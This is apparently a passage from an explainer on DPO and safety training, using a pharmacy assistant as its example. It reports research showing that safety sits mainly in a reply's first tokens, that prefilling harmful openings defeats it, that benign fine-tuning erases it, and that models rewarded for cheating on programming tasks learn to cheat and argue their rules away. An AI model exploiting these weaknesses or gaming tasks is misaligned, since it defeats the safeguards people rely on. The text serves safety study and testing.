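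The value vectors had again hardly moved, but the responses of all the neurons had changed slightly. A little over half of the neurons now contributed less to the toxic direction and the rest contributed more, with a net reduction. The team sorted the neurons that contributed to this reduction into four groups, including some neurons that push away from toxicity and had become more active. Copying the responses of all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two.

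*MetaSteer* (2026) uses a simpler approximation, treating DPO as adding roughly the same vector to the model's activations whatever the prompt, much like activation steering. The derivation is exact only for the first token at which two replies differ, and a fixed vector can't represent behaviour that depends on context. The approximation might describe a pharmacy assistant that becomes warmer everywhere, but not one that learns to be cheerful about parcels and direct in emergencies.

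### Safety in the first few words

The change may also affect some parts of a reply more than others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained chat models with their base models. On harmful answers, the two gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens but similar probabilities to later ones.

The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model answered 68.6% of those requests harmfully. When researchers started the base model's replies with a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the refusal's wording. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by teaching a model to begin its replies with a refusal.

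A model whose training mainly changed how its replies begin can pass an ordinary acceptance test but fail if a reply starts differently. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. These experiments didn't separate the effect of DPO from that of other safety training.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why both SFT and DPO might concentrate on the opening of a response. When training raises a token's log-probability, the push on that token's score is $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability. If a refusal's first word has a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. Once the refusal has begun, the base model may already give the next word a probability of 0.95, so the push is only 0.05.

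The proof assumes near-certainty about later words, but the measured probabilities appear closer to 0.5, so the real effect should be weaker. The proof also applies to the start of training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise traces the problem to a training signal that is strong in early positions and weakens later.

DPO can have a deeper effect than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a staged form of DPO that lowered the probability of unsafe replies about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The same formula may explain the difference. As the probability of a rejected token falls from 0.95 to 0.5, the push against it grows from 0.05 to 0.5, so longer or harder training could reach tokens that were barely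 affected at first.

A model's internal signs of harmful content do not necessarily fade as it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that they became clearer further into a reply when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the model's internal state there. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and proposes having the model assess a request before it commits to an answer. The resulting changes are spread over the assessment instead of the first few words.

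Qi and colleagues suggest training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made their models more robust to several attacks. But when Zhang and colleagues added this technique to their own SFT method, all three of their models gave more harmful replies after later training than they did without the technique.

### When somebody trains the model again

A pharmacy might later train its assistant on a new product catalogue without intending to change its tone or safety behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested how well safety survives this kind of harmless training. They suspect that stock refusals are easy to learn but also easy to overwrite, because the same sentence answers every harmful request and has little connection to what the customer asked. In their sample, half of Llama 3's refusals began with the same few words, while the most common opening for ordinary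 answers appeared about 1% of the time.

Their remedy for DPO is to build the pairs from the model's own replies. The model writes 50 replies to each prompt. A reward model gives each reply a helpfulness score $r$, and a cost model gives it a harm score $c$, which is negative for safe replies. The chosen reply is the one with the lowest product $r \times c$ among those that are safe enough, which favours replies that are helpful and clearly safe. The rejected reply is normally the most harmful of the 50.

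With the invented scores from the Safe RLHF example, the careful ibuprofen reply gets 2.5 × −1.0 = −2.5, and the disclaimer gets 0.5 × −1.2 = −0.6. The method chooses the careful reply and rejects the breezy one, which has a positive cost. No step measures how natural a reply sounds, so the method relies on the model having written it.

The table compares these pairs with a dataset's existing pairs. It shows how often each model gave harmful answers to harmful prompts, first after DPO and then after further SFT on ordinary instructions.

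| Model and pairs | After DPO | After further SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, existing pairs | 0.1% | 75.4% |
| Mistral, own replies | 0.2% | 71.3% |
| Alpaca, existing pairs | 66.3% | 86.8% |
| Alpaca, own replies | 58.1% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna, existing pairs | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| Vicuna, own replies | 3.5% | 45.8% |

After further training, every model answered harmful prompts less often with the new pairs, but this improvement was tiny compared with the safety lost in that training. Mistral was almost perfectly safe after DPO, but it answered nearly three quarters of harmful prompts after further training on data that contained nothing harmful. On Alpaca and Vicuna, the advantage of the new pairs shrank during further training, so they did more to improve initial safety than to preserve it.

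Another test on Alpaca compared ways of picking the chosen reply from the safe candidates. Random selection led to 61.0% harmful replies, almost the same as the 60.8% from the helpfulness-and-safety rule. Choosing the replies to which the original model assigned the highest probability gave 58.6%, and choosing those with the lowest gave 65.8%. This supports a link between familiar wording and durability, but the rates differ greatly from those in the main experiment, so they are useful only for comparison within this test.

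The method also discards prompts for which none of the 50 replies is safe enough, which removed 34% of the prompts for Alpaca and about 11% for the other two. At the pharmacy, the assistant would most need training on these questions, so a pharmacist should write the chosen replies for them.

### When later training rewards the opposite

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested what happens when later training rewards misbehaviour, which ordinary SFT doesn't do. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules, including to avoid harm, to be honest and never to game an evaluation. A fourth rule was to prefer certain cheeses, which made it easy to measure whether the model had adopted the character.

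Their character training used synthetic documents about the constitution, then SFT, then 60 steps of GRPO in which a judge rewarded answers that followed the constitution. It did not include DPO.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Before this training, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of such requests. After 60 steps, the rate was 82% for the original model and 60% for the character-trained models. By 120 steps, the difference had almost disappeared. Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts held the rate to 65%.

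A model trained without the rule against harm resisted about as well, so that rule doesn't explain the delay. The character-trained models also retained their rules. Their written reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model.

A second experiment rewarded models for passing programming tasks, which they could do by cheating, and the character-trained models learned to cheat. Some of their character survived outside the rewarded behaviour. They still cheated about half as often as the original model on written tasks unlike the programming ones, and their preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted through both experiments. Khursheed and colleagues used one mid-sized model, trained it once on each version of the constitution, and made the opposing reward deliberately artificial.

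These results show that rewarding the opposite behaviour can override the effects of a longer course of training, even one with its own reinforcement learning stage. They don't measure how durable DPO is. Assuming that DPO on a few hundred triples would be more durable is unwise, but only a direct comparison could show whether it is less so. The pharmacy should run DPO after any other planned training, keep its triples so that it can repeat the run, and avoid rewarding the assistant for sales or customer ratings without checking what those rewards encourage.

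### A release checklist

The thresholds below are illustrative, and the pharmacists should set their own before they see any results. If a sound assistant had a 5% chance of failing each of eight tests, it would have about a one-in-three chance of failing at least one by bad luck. The staff can therefore repeat a failed test once on fresh prompts, unless the failure was a dangerous reply.

None of the models in the table from the Arabic study would have met both refusal limits. Since DPO may leave the unwanted ability in place, the pharmacy should also keep a separate filter for the most dangerous requests, whatever the test results.

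| Test | Sample | Release the new assistant only if |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and tone | 200 prompts, compared blind in both orders | It scores at least 57% against the old assistant |
| Facts and warnings | 300 questions about medicines, with a pharmacist reading every reply | There are no dangerous errors, which suggests a true rate below 1% |
| Benign requests | 500 independent prompts | It refuses at most 15, which puts the upper limit of the 95% interval at 4.9% |
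| Harmful requests | 500 independent prompts | It fails to refuse at most 15, and no reply gives usable instructions for serious harm |
| Conversations | 100 scripts of five customer messages | The last reply keeps the voice in at least 90, and every emergency gets the urgent instruction first |
| Other languages and spellings | The two refusal tests, repeated for each | It meets the same limits; otherwise staff answer those messages |
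| Sorting messages and other existing jobs | 800 items, given to both assistants | The 95% interval rules out a fall of more than 2 points |
| The judge | 200 replies, half from each assistant | It agrees with the pharmacists on at least 90% of each assistant's replies |
| Any later training or change of numerical format | The whole list | The assistant passes again |
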